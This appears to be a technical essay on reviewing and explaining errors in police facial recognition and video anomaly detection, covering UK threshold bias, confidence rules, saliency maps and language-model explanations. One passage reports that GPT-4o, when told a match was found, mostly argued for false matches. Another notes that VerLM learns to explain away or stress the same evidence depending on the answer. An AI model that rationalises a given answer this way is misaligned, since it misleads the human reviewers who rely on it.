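In the laboratory's test, a threshold reduced false results for every group but made them less evenly spread between groups. Without a threshold, every search returns someone, and the top candidates were spread fairly evenly across the six groups when the search images were too. With a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of wrong top candidates and white men 4%. A force that looked only at the balance between groups might decide to remove the threshold, which would increase false results for every group.

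*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads.

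Biometric Update's summary of the police inspectorate's 2026 report dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the investigation's dates. On either account, the higher threshold seems to have lasted only weeks. The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025, more than a year later.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because a potential match may be the wrong person. According to Biometric Update, the inspectorate found that false positives and successful matches both fell, but the published accounts give no separate figures. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about seven true matches in every hundred and removed all the false ones. Those tests used sharp photographs, and CCTV stills are often much worse, so the real loss was probably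 larger. Without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct, neither side could show that its threshold was better.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the test database. Based on the laboratory's figures, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike.

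The Home Office defends the lower setting by pointing out that a trained operator and an investigator must both examine any potential match. This relies on the reviewers, rather than the threshold, to catch false matches. Lowering the threshold also shifts harm from victims whose cases would go unsolved to people who come under suspicion because they resemble someone else. Applying the cost rule to these harms requires someone to decide how many lost leads are worth one innocent suspect, and the police made that decision without consulting the public.

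As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match. The inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

Better software would ease the conflict. The Home Office has bought a replacement, the Idemia software described earlier. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the software performed perfectly at middle thresholds for every demographic group. But the campaign group Big Brother Watch, responding to the inspectorate's report, complained that police were still using the old algorithm at biased settings.

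### Confident errors

A rule based on the model's own confidence leaves some errors unreviewed even when the confidence is accurate. For example, if 9,000 outputs each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and another 1,000 each have a 10% chance, a rule that reviews everything above 2% sends only the 1,000 to a person. That group contains about 100 errors. The other 9,000 outputs contain about 45 errors that nobody checks. Under the cost rule, leaving those outputs unreviewed is the right choice, because reviewing them would cost 18,000 units to prevent 4,500 units of harm.

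Now suppose the model is overconfident, and the 9,000 outputs it rates at 0.5% are actually wrong 3% of the time. They contain 270 errors, worth 27,000 units, so reviewing all of them would be worthwhile. The rule still skips them because it uses the model's 0.5% estimate. The review queue looks the same as before, so it would not alert the operator to the change.

Identical twins are one example. The National Physical Laboratory had one pair among its 401 volunteers, and the similarity score between the two fell within the normal range for two images of the same person. The software never mistook one twin for the other in the test. But if only one of them were in a police database, a search for the other could return a false match with a high score, and no band around the threshold would catch it. The laboratory left comparisons between the twins out of its error rates, so its finding of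 no false matches at 0.9 does not cover them.

When conditions change, a system can make many errors with high confidence. One measure of confidence in Doku's tests on film ratings was how much past data the system held. When people's tastes changed, this measure did no better than choosing cases at random, judged by how often accuracy fell as the cut-off rose. The system had plenty of data, but the data described old tastes. A video system with years of footage of a car park could fail in the same way after the owner changes the layout. Measuring disagreement between several models helped in Doku's tests but did not fully solve the problem.

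Reviewing every alert puts confident false matches in front of a person, but with a high score and no warning that they are wrong. It doesn't catch misses, because they produce no alert. Loosening a confidence rule also creates a lot of extra work, because it adds the next most doubtful cases first and the confident errors last. Finding those errors sooner requires information other than the model's confidence, such as the size of the face in the image or a random sample of the outputs that the rule doesn't send to review.

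## Flagging and explaining a doubtful face match

Besides the score, evidence about a face match can come from the condition of the images and from how closely the other faces in the database resemble the search image.

### Image quality, one component at a time

A quality check can give one number for the whole image or separate measures for components such as sharpness, lighting, head angle, the size of the face and whether anything covers it. One number is easier to use in a review rule, but it can hide a serious fault. If an image scores 90 out of 100 for sharpness, 85 for lighting, 80 for head angle and 10 for size, the average is about 66, so the image passes a cut-off of 60 although the face is tiny. Setting a separate minimum for each component would catch this fault.

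Component measures also suggest how to fix a poor image. A guard can ask someone at a door to take off their sunglasses, and an investigator whose image shows a small, blurred face can look for a better frame.

The right minimum depends on the algorithm. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) damaged search images in one way at a time and measured how often they could tell whether the person was in the database. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results below are for white men in one of their two datasets.

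| Face recognition network | Undamaged | Blurred | Shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (older) | 94% | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| ArcFace | 96% | 84% | 72% | 83% |
| AdaFace (designed for poor images) | 97% | 94% | 90% | 95% |

FaceNet's results were worthless on 28-pixel faces, while AdaFace lost only about seven points. An operator therefore has to set the limits by testing its own algorithm. Real images may be worse than the test images, because a CCTV still can be small, blurred and badly lit at once. No quality measure will detect a lookalike in a sharp photograph.

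### Why a search always returns somebody

A search without a threshold only sorts faces by similarity score, so it returns the closest ones even when the person isn't in the database. It can't report that none of them match. Bhatta and colleagues point out that most academic research assumes the person is in the database, which leaves this error out of the results.

In an "open-set" search, the person may not be in the database. Erlygin (2024), in *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition*, gives three reasons to doubt the result. The image may be poor, the top score may be close to the threshold, or several people in the database may resemble the search image about equally. The reject option described earlier deals with scores near the threshold, but even when the top score is well above it, another person can score almost as high.

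Erlygin's method assigns a probability to each person in the database and to the possibility that the person is absent. Each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(κs), where *s* is their similarity score and κ is a constant that the designer sets. Suppose κ is 50 and, for simplicity, we ignore the chance that the person is absent. If the top two candidates score 0.60 and 0.58, the first gets a probability of 73% and the second 27%. If the runner-up scores only 0.20, the first gets almost 100%, although a threshold on the top score would treat both searches the same.

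The method then allows for image quality. A network estimates how far the template of this image could be from the template of a perfect photograph, and the method averages the probabilities over that range:

P(person | image) = ∫ P(person | template) p(template | image) d(template)

A blurred image has a wider range, which usually spreads the probability over more people. But a very poor photograph of someone in the database can produce a template that is far from everyone's, and a simple model would then assign a probability of nearly 100% to the person being absent. Erlygin avoids this by treating "someone else" as a continuous range of possible strangers, so it remains uncertain which stranger a poor image shows. Erlygin reports that the combined measure identified errors better than image quality alone in tests on faces, voices, and photographs of whales and dolphins.

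Comparing the top candidate with the runner-up helps flag a doubtful match when two people in the database look alike. It is less useful when the wanted man is not in the database but his only lookalike is. The lookalike may then score high and well above the runner-up, so the comparison would show little uncertainty.

### Checking the candidate's other photographs

Bhatta and colleagues propose a method for flagging doubtful face matches that uses the other photographs a database often holds of the same person. If a search has found the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top. A stranger may resemble the person being searched for in just one photograph because of an expression, a beard or the lighting, and then the stranger's other photographs should rank much lower.

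The method has three steps:

1. Search the database and take the person in the top-ranked photograph.
2. Find the ranks of three other photographs of that person.
3. Give those ranks to a small neural network, which classifies the person in the search image as present in the database or absent.

For example, ranks of 2, 3 and 6 would suggest that the person is present, while 40, 310 and 2,200 would suggest a chance resemblance.

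To train the network, the researchers chose people with at least five photographs and used the most recent one as the search image. They ran each search twice, first with four other photographs of the person in the database and then with none. The second search could only return the wrong person, so it showed the network what results look like when the person isn't in the database. The researchers compared people only within the same demographic group, because in the documented false arrests the suspect and the person arrested belonged to the same group.

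On undamaged images of Black men, with AdaFace as the face recognition network, the method was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a similarity threshold. CAFace, which merges a person's photographs into one better template, was right 87.1% of the time. On images shrunk to 28 pixels, the method was right 93.3% of the time and CAFace 93.5%.

The comparison probably understates how well a threshold can perform. The researchers set the threshold to allow only one false result in 10,000 searches, and such a strict setting misses many people who are present. A looser one might have been right more often overall.

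The accuracy figure also depends on the person being absent in exactly half the searches. Suppose the method is wrong 2.5% of the time in each direction, and 800 of a police force's 1,000 searches are for people who aren't in the database. The method would classify 20 of those 800 wrongly as present and 195 of the other 200 correctly as present, so about one in eleven of its "present" results would be wrong.

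The method would also be hard to use in practice. It needs at least two photographs of the candidate and works best with four, but a large NIST evaluation that Bhatta and colleagues cite had about two per person (30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people). The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each kind of image damage, so a user would have to identify the damage before choosing a classifier. Component quality measures could help identify it. Ranks would also mean something different in the Police National Database, which has about 19 million photographs, than in the researchers' largest group, which had about 4,500 people with four photographs each.

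The method should work better on chance resemblances than on lasting ones. If a wanted man isn't in the database but his identical twin is, all the twin's photographs may rank near the top.

Still, the numbers that trigger this warning also serve as its explanation. A reviewer can be told that the candidate's other photographs ranked 40th, 310th and 2,200th, and can then open those photographs and look.

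### Covering parts of the face

Saliency maps show which parts of the two faces produced the similarity score. One way to make them is to cover parts of a face and see how the score changes. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, do this with a method called S-RISE. It applies 1,000 random masks to an image, multiplies each mask by the score it produced, and adds up the results. Areas that were visible when the score was high get the largest totals.

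CorrRISE, which Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, introduced, replaces the sum with a correlation. It works as follows for two images, A and B:

1. Generate a random mask. The later version of the method uses ten squares of 30 by 30 pixels on an image of 112 by 112, which together hide roughly half of it.
2. Cover those parts of image A and leave image B alone. Covering both could raise the score simply because both images now contain masks.
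3. Calculate the similarity score between the covered A and the intact B.
4. Repeat with new masks, 500 times in the first version and 1,000 in the later one.
5. For each pixel of A, calculate the correlation between whether it was visible and the score.
6. Mark pixels with a positive correlation as similar and those with a negative correlation as dissimilar.
7. Do the same for image B.

Here is a toy example with four masks and three regions. The first mask covers only background.

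| Mask | Eyes | Mouth | Hat | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | Visible | Visible | 0.70 |
| 2 | Visible | Covered | Covered | 0.70 |
| 3 | Covered | Visible | Covered | 0.40 |
| 4 | Covered | Covered | Visible | 0.20 |

The score averages 0.70 when the eyes are visible and 0.30 when they are covered, which gives a correlation of +0.94. The corresponding averages are 0.55 and 0.45 for the mouth, with a correlation of +0.24, and 0.45 and 0.55 for the hat, with a correlation of −0.24. The map would show the eyes as strongly similar, the mouth as weakly similar and the hat as weakly dissimilar.

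S-RISE would give the eyes a total of 1.40, the mouth 1.10 and the hat 0.90. The correlation is an improvement because the hat's total is positive even though the hat lowers the score.

However, correlation doesn't depend on the size of the scores. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, the map would be the same, even though a score of 0.07 is far too low for a match. In practice, maps for pairs of different people tend to be paler, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this. A reviewer therefore needs the score and the threshold beside the map.

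Areas marked "dissimilar" can also mislead. In Lu and colleagues' examples, the dissimilar areas on matching pairs are often hats, face masks or background. When one photograph shows a face from the front and the other from the side, the map marks an eye that is missing from the side view. None of these differences suggests that the images show two different people.

### The gradient method

CorrRISE is slow because it runs the network again for every mask. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) describes an alternative, FGGB, that uses gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change one of the network's outputs.

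FGGB calculates a gradient map for each number in the template of image A. It weights each map by that number's contribution to the similarity score, minus an equal share of the threshold. Suppose a template has only three numbers, which contribute 0.25, 0.20 and −0.05 to a score of 0.40, and the threshold is 0.30. Each number's share of the threshold is 0.10, so the weights are 0.15, 0.10 and −0.15. Adding the weighted maps gives positive values for similar areas and negative values for dissimilar ones. The weights always add up to the score minus the threshold, here 0.10, so unlike CorrRISE, FGGB accounts for how far the pair's score is from the threshold.

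The two methods need different access to the system. CorrRISE needs only the scores, so a police force could use it on a vendor's sealed product, provided the product accepts thousands of altered images. FGGB needs the templates and the network's gradients, so in practice the vendor has to supply the model or build in the feature. Lu and colleagues call FGGB "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with different kinds of network, but it still needs access to the network's internals.

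Lu and colleagues say gradient methods are more efficient but give no running times, so it is hard to judge how much time FGGB saves over CorrRISE. CorrRISE needs 1,000 runs of the network. FGGB needs 512 gradient maps for each image, one for each number in a typical template, but calculating a gradient usually takes at least as long as running the network once.

*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) compares how well saliency maps identify the pixels that matter for recognition. The researchers covered the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how fast recognition accuracy fell. A faster fall gives a lower score, which is better.

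For similar areas, CorrRISE and FGGB perform almost equally, scoring 23.4 and 25.7 on a standard set of photographs, where lower is better. For dissimilar areas, FGGB does much better, scoring 45.0 against 79.6 for CorrRISE. Two different people usually have a low similarity score to begin with, so covering part of a face barely changes it, which leaves CorrRISE little to measure. A correction to CorrRISE lowered its test score to 63.7, still well behind FGGB. The same team developed both methods and the test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

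### What a map shows for a candidate list

For a one-to-many search, Lu and colleagues use CorrRISE to compare the search image with each of the top five candidates in turn. Each candidate gets a map of the areas that resemble the search image. In one example, the maps highlight the centre of the second candidate's face, the third candidate's nose, and the glasses worn by the fourth and fifth. A reviewer could reasonably give the last two less attention, since anyone can wear similar glasses.

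Each map compares one candidate with the search image, so it doesn't directly show why the first candidate outranked the second. Five convincing maps are also no evidence that the right person is on the list. If the person isn't in the database, the method will still highlight whatever each of the five strangers has in common with the search image.

The choice of method can also change the explanation. For the top candidate in another example, CorrRISE highlighted the nose and beard, FGGB the nose, and a third method the eyebrows. At least some of these maps must be incomplete, and a reviewer who sees only one can't tell whether it is.

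CorrRISE narrowly beat FGGB in a test of candidate-list explanations, scoring 14.3 to FGGB's 14.7 (lower is better). The researchers tested only the explanation maps of the search image, because testing every candidate's map would have taken too long. The maps a reviewer would see on the candidates therefore remain largely untested.

### Explanations in words

Reviewers may find a sentence easier to use than a heat map. Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *VerLM*, built a model that takes two face images and a written prompt, and produces a written explanation of whether they show the same person. It combines a face recognition network with GPT-2, an early language model, and training has three stages:

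1. The developers start with a face network and a language model that have each learned their own task.
2. They freeze both and train only the layers that connect them, so that the language model can use the face templates.
3. They unfreeze everything and train the whole system slowly.

VerLM was trained on 79,771 pairs of faces, of which 7,689 matched. Another model, Llama 3.2, wrote the explanations VerLM was meant to imitate. Llama first described each face separately, then combined the two descriptions into a paragraph. It had been given the correct answer when it wrote the paragraph.

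VerLM's training explanations teach it to treat the same evidence differently depending on whether the faces match. In one example, a matching pair differs slightly in eye colour, and the text suggests that lighting could be the cause. In another, where the faces don't match, the text cites eye colour as a reason to think they are different people. Either explanation might be reasonable for its pair, but a model that learns to explain away differences in matches and stress them in non-matches can justify a wrong answer as well as a right one.

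Hannan and colleagues scored VerLM by how closely its wording resembled Llama's. On one measure of similarity, it scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.32 and 0.33 for two simpler designs. These scores don't measure whether the explanation is faithful, and the paper's main results don't include how often VerLM identified a match correctly. In one of the paper's examples, Llama describes both people as having heart-shaped faces, while VerLM describes one of them as having a round face. The researchers list tests of faithfulness and usefulness as future work.

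The earlier example of GPT-4o defending wrong matches comes from *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, which also tested how much the prompt's wording mattered, using 50 false matches from AdaFace. When told that AdaFace had found a match and asked why the two images showed the same person, GPT-4o gave the right answer in only six cases. When given just the score and asked for the reason, it was right in 12. When simply asked whether the two images showed the same person, it was right in all 50.

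A designer should therefore ask the language model for its judgement before giving it AdaFace's result. The answer is then a second opinion, not an explanation of AdaFace's score, and the screen should label it that way. Fifty pairs from one dataset are too few to show that GPT-4o would do as well on CCTV images.

### Combining several models

*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, published in August 2026, tests whether vision-language models perform better together than alone. The researchers took 200,000 pairs of photographs, half of them matching, and asked four open models to give each pair a score from 0 to 1 and a short justification. They then passed the results from two models to a third, which gave the final score. Depending on the version, the third model received the scores alone or with the justifications, the photographs, or both.

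The table gives two measures of error. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The last column shows how many true matches a system misses when its threshold allows only one false match in 10,000 comparisons of different people.

| System | Equal error rate | True matches missed at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace (face recognition only) | 5.6% | 6.1% |
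| MagFace (face recognition only) | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemma alone | 1.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen alone | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| InternVL, given Qwen's and Gemma's scores | 1.2% | 22.0% |

The vision-language models look much better than the specialist ones on the first measure, but they are much worse at the strict threshold, which matters more for security. One likely reason is that they tend to give scores in steps of 0.05, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold.

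The specialist models' results are also suspiciously poor. AdaFace missed about 6% of true matches here, but less than 1% in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, which used the same photo collection. Its miss rate here hardly changed as the threshold rose, which suggests something went wrong with a fixed share of the images, perhaps when the software located and cropped the faces. The claim that the combined models beat specialist face recognition needs a fairer test.

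The written justifications barely affected accuracy. When the third model received both the justifications and the scores, the best equal error rate was 1.22%, compared with 1.17% for scores alone. With scores alone, the third model may have just averaged them, since Gemma and Qwen produced identical results when given the same two sets of scores. Adding the photographs lowered Gemma's error rate to 1.08% but raised the rates for InternVL and Ovis, the fourth model.

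The researchers judged the explanations by reading selected cases, including each model's most confident errors. They checked whether each explanation referred to visible features, named specific ones, compared the two faces, expressed suitable doubt and contained no invented details. Gemma's false match with a score of 0.92, mentioned earlier, shows why most of these checks are not enough, because its description of the shared features was accurate and specific. It clearly failed only the check for suitable doubt, which a reviewer can't apply without already suspecting an error.

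A review rule based on borderline scores wouldn't have caught this match either. When Gemma is used alone, a threshold of about 0.87 limits false matches to one in 1,000 comparisons of different people, and this match scored well above that, at 0.92.

### When "the eyes and nose matched" is true of two people

Saliency maps have the same problem with lookalikes. Lu and colleagues give two examples in which ArcFace matched different people. CorrRISE highlighted the nose and mouth as similar and found no significant dissimilar area. The maps appear to show correctly why the score was high, because the error came from a real resemblance between the faces.

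If a faithful explanation lists the eyes and nose as the features that matched, a reviewer can infer that the score came from the face and not from the background or a pair of glasses. A match that depends on glasses deserves more suspicion. But the reviewer can't infer that the two people are the same, because lookalikes have similar eyes and noses too.

An explanation that mentions the eyes and nose may add little evidence that a match is correct. As a rough illustration, suppose 90% of the matches that reach a reviewer are correct, and the explanation mentions these features in 95% of correct matches and 90% of false ones. Reading it should raise the reviewer's confidence from 90% to only 90.5%. Now suppose the reviewer notices a mole that is clear in one photograph and missing from the other, and that reviewers notice such a difference in 1% of correct matches and 30% of false ones. This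 should lower the reviewer's confidence from 90% to 23%.

The reviewer may have to find that mole without help from the explanation. The networks in these studies shrink each face to 112 by 112 pixels, which can erase a small mark. The faces may still differ when the map shows no dissimilar area, because the map shows only the differences that the method found to lower the score. A second algorithm can sometimes help. AdaFace gave the right answer on one pair that ArcFace wrongly matched, and its map showed strong dissimilar areas. Otherwise the reviewer has to compare the ears, scars and moles that the explanation leaves out, using the original photographs at full size.

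## Flagging and explaining unusual events on video

Whether an event is unusual depends on where it happens. A punch is routine in a boxing gym but an emergency on a station platform. A video detector can learn what is usual from footage of the site or from a collection of labelled videos, and its explanations depend on which it used.

### Learning normal activity at one site

A fixed camera records plenty of ordinary activity and few unusual events. Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, call this the most common situation they have met in practice. Developers can train a detector on the ordinary footage alone, then use it to score how much new footage differs. The detector learns local rules, for example that people walk on a certain pavement but not in a certain lane.

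One way to flag unusual events on video is to train a neural network to predict the next frame of normal footage. The network predicts badly when something new happens, and the size of its error is the anomaly score. But each new camera needs its own trained network.

Another way is to store examples of normal events, called exemplars, and measure how much each new event differs from the closest one. The software goes through the normal footage and stores an example only if it differs enough from those already stored. Each new camera needs its own set of exemplars, but the software doesn't have to be retrained.

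Both methods treat anything missing from the normal footage as unusual, including the first snow of winter. They also treat anything in that footage as normal, so if it shows staff propping open a fire door, the site will get no alerts when they do it again.

### Learning from labelled videos

The other main approach uses videos labelled only by whether they contain an anomaly. These labels take little work, because nobody has to mark when the event happens. In 2018 Waqas Sultani, Chen Chen and Mubarak Shah applied multiple-instance learning to surveillance video with such labels. Their software cuts each video into segments and scores each one. Training then compares only the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one.

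| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video labelled anomalous | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.3 |
| Video labelled normal | 0.1 | **0.4** | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A simple version of the training penalty is

loss = max(0, 1 − highest anomalous score + highest normal score),

which here is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. To reduce it, training raises the 0.7 and lowers the 0.4.

The model has to infer which segment the label refers to. If it picks segment 3, which shows a man running for a bus, and the theft is in segment 4, this step rewards the wrong segment. Other videos should correct the mistake, because people also run for buses in normal footage. They won't correct it if most of the anomalous videos come from night-time cameras, and the model may then learn to flag darkness.

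A model trained this way applies the same definition of "anomalous" to every camera. That works for explosions, but not for cycling on a footpath, which is anomalous only where cycling is banned.

Some newer systems use a pretrained vision-language model without training it further. Zou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting*, found that for some crimes, asking the model about visible actions, such as whether there is fire or smoke, worked much better than asking whether there was any anomaly. Their system, ASK-HINT, uses six such questions, which a model condensed from a longer list covering the crime types in the test data. It will therefore tend to find the kinds of event its designers listed.

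ASK-HINT's answer format puts the verdict before a short reason. Language models generate text from left to right, so the written reason can't have influenced the verdict.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows results on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of crime and accident, and XD-Violence, which includes film and online clips.

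| System | How it learns | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VadCLIP | Video-level labels | 88.0% | – |
| VERA | Untrained model, with questions learned from labelled videos | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| LATERN | Untrained model, with a memory of earlier footage | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| ASK-HINT | Untrained model, with questions about actions | 89.8% | 90.3% |

*LATERN* (Piehl and Ye, 2026) reports the best AUC in its comparison but leaves out ASK-HINT, which scored higher on both datasets. The two systems use different vision-language models, so the gap may not come from their designs. AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms each system raises.

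### Heat maps

A detector that predicts frames can produce a heat map with almost no extra work. It compares the predicted frame with the real one, pixel by pixel, and averages the errors to get the score. If four regions of a frame have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.20, the score is 0.06, and the last region accounts for 83% of it. The heat map shows these errors before the detector averages them, so it is a step in computing the score.

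Such a map is faithful but may still highlight the wrong place. Mumcu and colleagues tested several detectors on ComplexVAD, a dataset of more than 3.6 million frames of a busy street with a pedestrian crossing. One detector, the network MemAE, reconstructs frames from a memory of normal ones.

| Detector | Right frames | Right regions | Right tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAE (reconstructs frames) | 58% | 0.05% | 0% |
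| Scene-Graph (object attributes) | 60% | 19% | 64% |
| MLLM-EVAD (written descriptions) | 61% | 24% | 68% |
| Scene-Graph and MLLM-EVAD together | 63% | 25% | 70% |

MemAE's AUC, in the first column, is only slightly worse than the others'. The second column measures how many of the anomalous regions each detector finds, and MemAE finds almost none. An operator following its heat map would usually be looking at something normal.

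The last two columns are also more lenient measures than they appear, because they average the detection rate over settings that allow from zero to one false region per frame. At 30 frames a second, one false region per frame is 108,000 an hour, before any merging of neighbouring frames.

Other kinds of network need a separate method to produce the heat map, such as covering parts of the picture, as CorrRISE does for faces. That map isn't used to calculate the score. Either way, a heat map shows where to look but not what is wrong. A bright patch at a platform edge could mean a dropped bag, a person standing too close, or a reflection.

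### Object attributes and tracks

A detector can instead store facts about each object, such as its type, size, location and path. Scene-Graph, in the table above, also stores body pose and the links between objects that are close together. It measures how different two objects are by the attribute that differs most.

Suppose a cyclist differs from the closest normal example by 0.1 in size, 0.2 in location and 0.9 in path. The score is 0.9, the largest of the three differences, and it comes from the path. The software can use the same calculation to tell the operator that the cyclist is riding against the usual direction, and the operator can check this by watching the clip.

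The number of people in view is an even simpler attribute. icetana AI (2026), a video analytics company, announced a feature that explains an alert by comparing the scene with the previous day or week. One example reads, "3 people were in the scene, 50% more than this time last week." A green box marks the area. The company says this helps security staff respond faster and with more confidence, but its announcement gives no measurements.

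In that example, "50% more" means one extra person, but the percentage makes the increase sound larger. The comparison could also mislead if last week included a public holiday. icetana AI says the text describes the behaviour that triggered the alert, but a buyer should ask whether the count determines the score or whether the software looks up the comparison afterwards.

Attributes can describe only what the designer chose to measure. In one ComplexVAD clip, a person sits in a large box, filming with a phone, while someone else pushes the box. Their speed and path might match any pedestrian's, so a system needs a way to describe what the two people are doing.

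### A store of normal descriptions

The system that Mumcu and colleagues propose, MLLM-EVAD, does this with sentences. For each moment of video it works as follows:

1. Detect the objects, track them for about a second, and pair up those that are close together.
2. Cut out the area around each pair, or around an object on its own, at the start and end of that second. Draw a red rectangle around each object.
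3. Ask a vision-language model to describe in a simple sentence what the objects are doing.
4. Convert the sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
5. Compare it with the stored sentences from normal footage of the same site.

If *r* is the new sentence and *e* is any stored one, the anomaly score is

score(r) = 1 − max cos(r, e).

A sentence scores 0.20 if its similarity to its closest stored match is 0.80, and 0.70 if that similarity is 0.30.

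The system calculates the score from the same description that serves as the explanation. The operator sees this description beside the closest normal one. In one example, the system describes a person crouching on the ground, and the closest normal description is of a person walking across the grass.

However, the sentence may be wrong. If the model describes a man tying his shoelace as having collapsed, the score will be high and the text will correctly explain why. The operator can catch this mistake by watching the clip. If the model describes someone breaking into a car as standing beside it, there may be no alert, in which case the operator will never see the mistake.

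The store is also fairly coarse, because a normal sentence is added only if its distance from every stored sentence is above 0.65. An activity that occurred in the normal footage can therefore score as high as 0.65 when it happens again, and the alert threshold has to allow for that.

MLLM-EVAD found more of the anomalous regions on ComplexVAD than Scene-Graph did, as the table shows. On two other datasets, many anomalies involve direction or speed. Mumcu and colleagues judged that descriptions alone would not be enough there, so they added the descriptions to a detector that already used object tracks. The gains were small. On footage of a city street, for example, the region measure rose from 30.9% to 31.1%. Descriptions seem to help most with interactions, while object tracks already reveal events such as a car driving on the wrong side of the road.

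Five people also rated explanations for ten clips on a scale from 1 to 5. MLLM-EVAD's descriptions averaged 3.8, compared with 4.2 for descriptions written by people. This is encouraging, but all ten clips showed real anomalies, so the test couldn't show whether MLLM-EVAD's descriptions help an operator recognise a false alarm or make it more convincing.

Running a large model on every pair of objects is slow, and the researchers name this as an obstacle to live use.

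### Captions tied to people and objects

A caption that mentions "an old man in a white shirt" is little use if three men in view fit the description. *Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection* (Song, Joo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by linking each caption to the outline of one person or object, tracked from frame to frame. Each caption describes appearance and movement in separate parts.

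Their work is a set of annotations and a benchmark, not a detector. It computes no anomaly score, so its captions are separate from whatever raised the alert. Annotators marked the people and objects involved in anomalies that earlier datasets had already identified, and labelled each as a perpetrator or a victim or target. Software then traced the outlines, and a vision-language model wrote 3,445 captions across eight datasets.

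Song and colleagues then tested whether current models could produce such captions on their own. They measured how well the outlines overlapped (0 for no overlap, 100 for a perfect fit) and had GPT-4o-mini score the captions against reference captions. The strongest system overall combined the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with the outlining tool SAM2.

| Qwen3-VL with SAM2 | Caption score | Outline overlap |
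|---|---|---|
| Perpetrators | 25.9 | 37.1 |
| Victims or targets | 4.7 | 8.0 |

The low figures for victims matter in a control room, where the operator may need to send help to the person who was hurt. The researchers suggest that victims are harder to find because their reactions are less visible than an attacker's movements. On one dataset of pedestrians, the same system wrongly marked an average of 9.5 people or objects per video as part of the anomaly. Another model wrote the reference captions, so the caption scores partly measure agreement between models.

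Linking text to an outline shows whom a claim is about, so the operator can check it quickly. The role labels, such as "perpetrator", are riskier because they prejudge what the operator is there to decide. One of the examples shows several people restraining a man, who might be the victim of an assault or a thief held by shop staff. Describing a man's movement as "covertly stealing items" has the same problem. For live alerts, it would be safer to say that he is putting items into a bag.

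### Joining segments into one event

Many systems that use vision-language models judge short video segments separately, so a single fight can produce a dozen alerts, each with a slightly different description. Piehl and Ye's LATERN system joins these segments and writes one explanation for the whole event.

The system divides the video into segments of 16 frames, or about half a second. For each one, a vision-language model gives a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation. The system also periodically gives the model a summary of earlier events, and a separate check discards summaries that don't fit the current picture. This check is necessary because adding every summary lowered the AUC on UCF-Crime from 86.4% to 84.7%, while adding only those that passed raised it to 86.7%.

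LATERN then calculates each segment's score from the verdict and the words of the explanation:

score = 0.90 × verdict + 0.05 × cue words − 0.25 × denials

The system scores each segment from a verdict of 1 or 0 and from cue words and denials in the text, and limits the score to between 0 and 1. Cue words include "weapon", "panic" and "running". Denials are phrases such as "there is no anomaly". A segment with a verdict of 1 scores 0.95 if the text contains one cue word, but 0.65 if it contains a denial and no cue words. A segment showing a man running for a bus scores 0.05 if the verdict is 0, because the text contains the word "running".

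LATERN finds events by repeatedly splitting the video in half, keeping the halves with a high enough peak or average score, and merging adjacent ones. For example, if eight segments score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the system drops the first half because every segment in it scores 0. It splits the second half into two pairs, keeps both because each contains a high score, and joins them into one event that includes the brief dip to 0.1.

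Finally, the vision-language model receives frames from the event and up to ten of the segment explanations, and writes an account of no more than four sentences.

The segment explanations affect the score only slightly. Removing the cue words and denials lowered the AUC from 87.6% to 87.4%, while removing the verdict lowered it to 67.0%. The system writes the event text, which an operator would read, after computing the scores, so this text doesn't affect them. The event text draws partly on the segment explanations and may repeat their mistakes.

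Joining segments reduced the average number of reported events per video from 14.9 to 2.5. When people compared explanations for 200 events, they preferred LATERN's event text 80.5% of the time. The explanation of the single most anomalous segment came second, at 11.5%.

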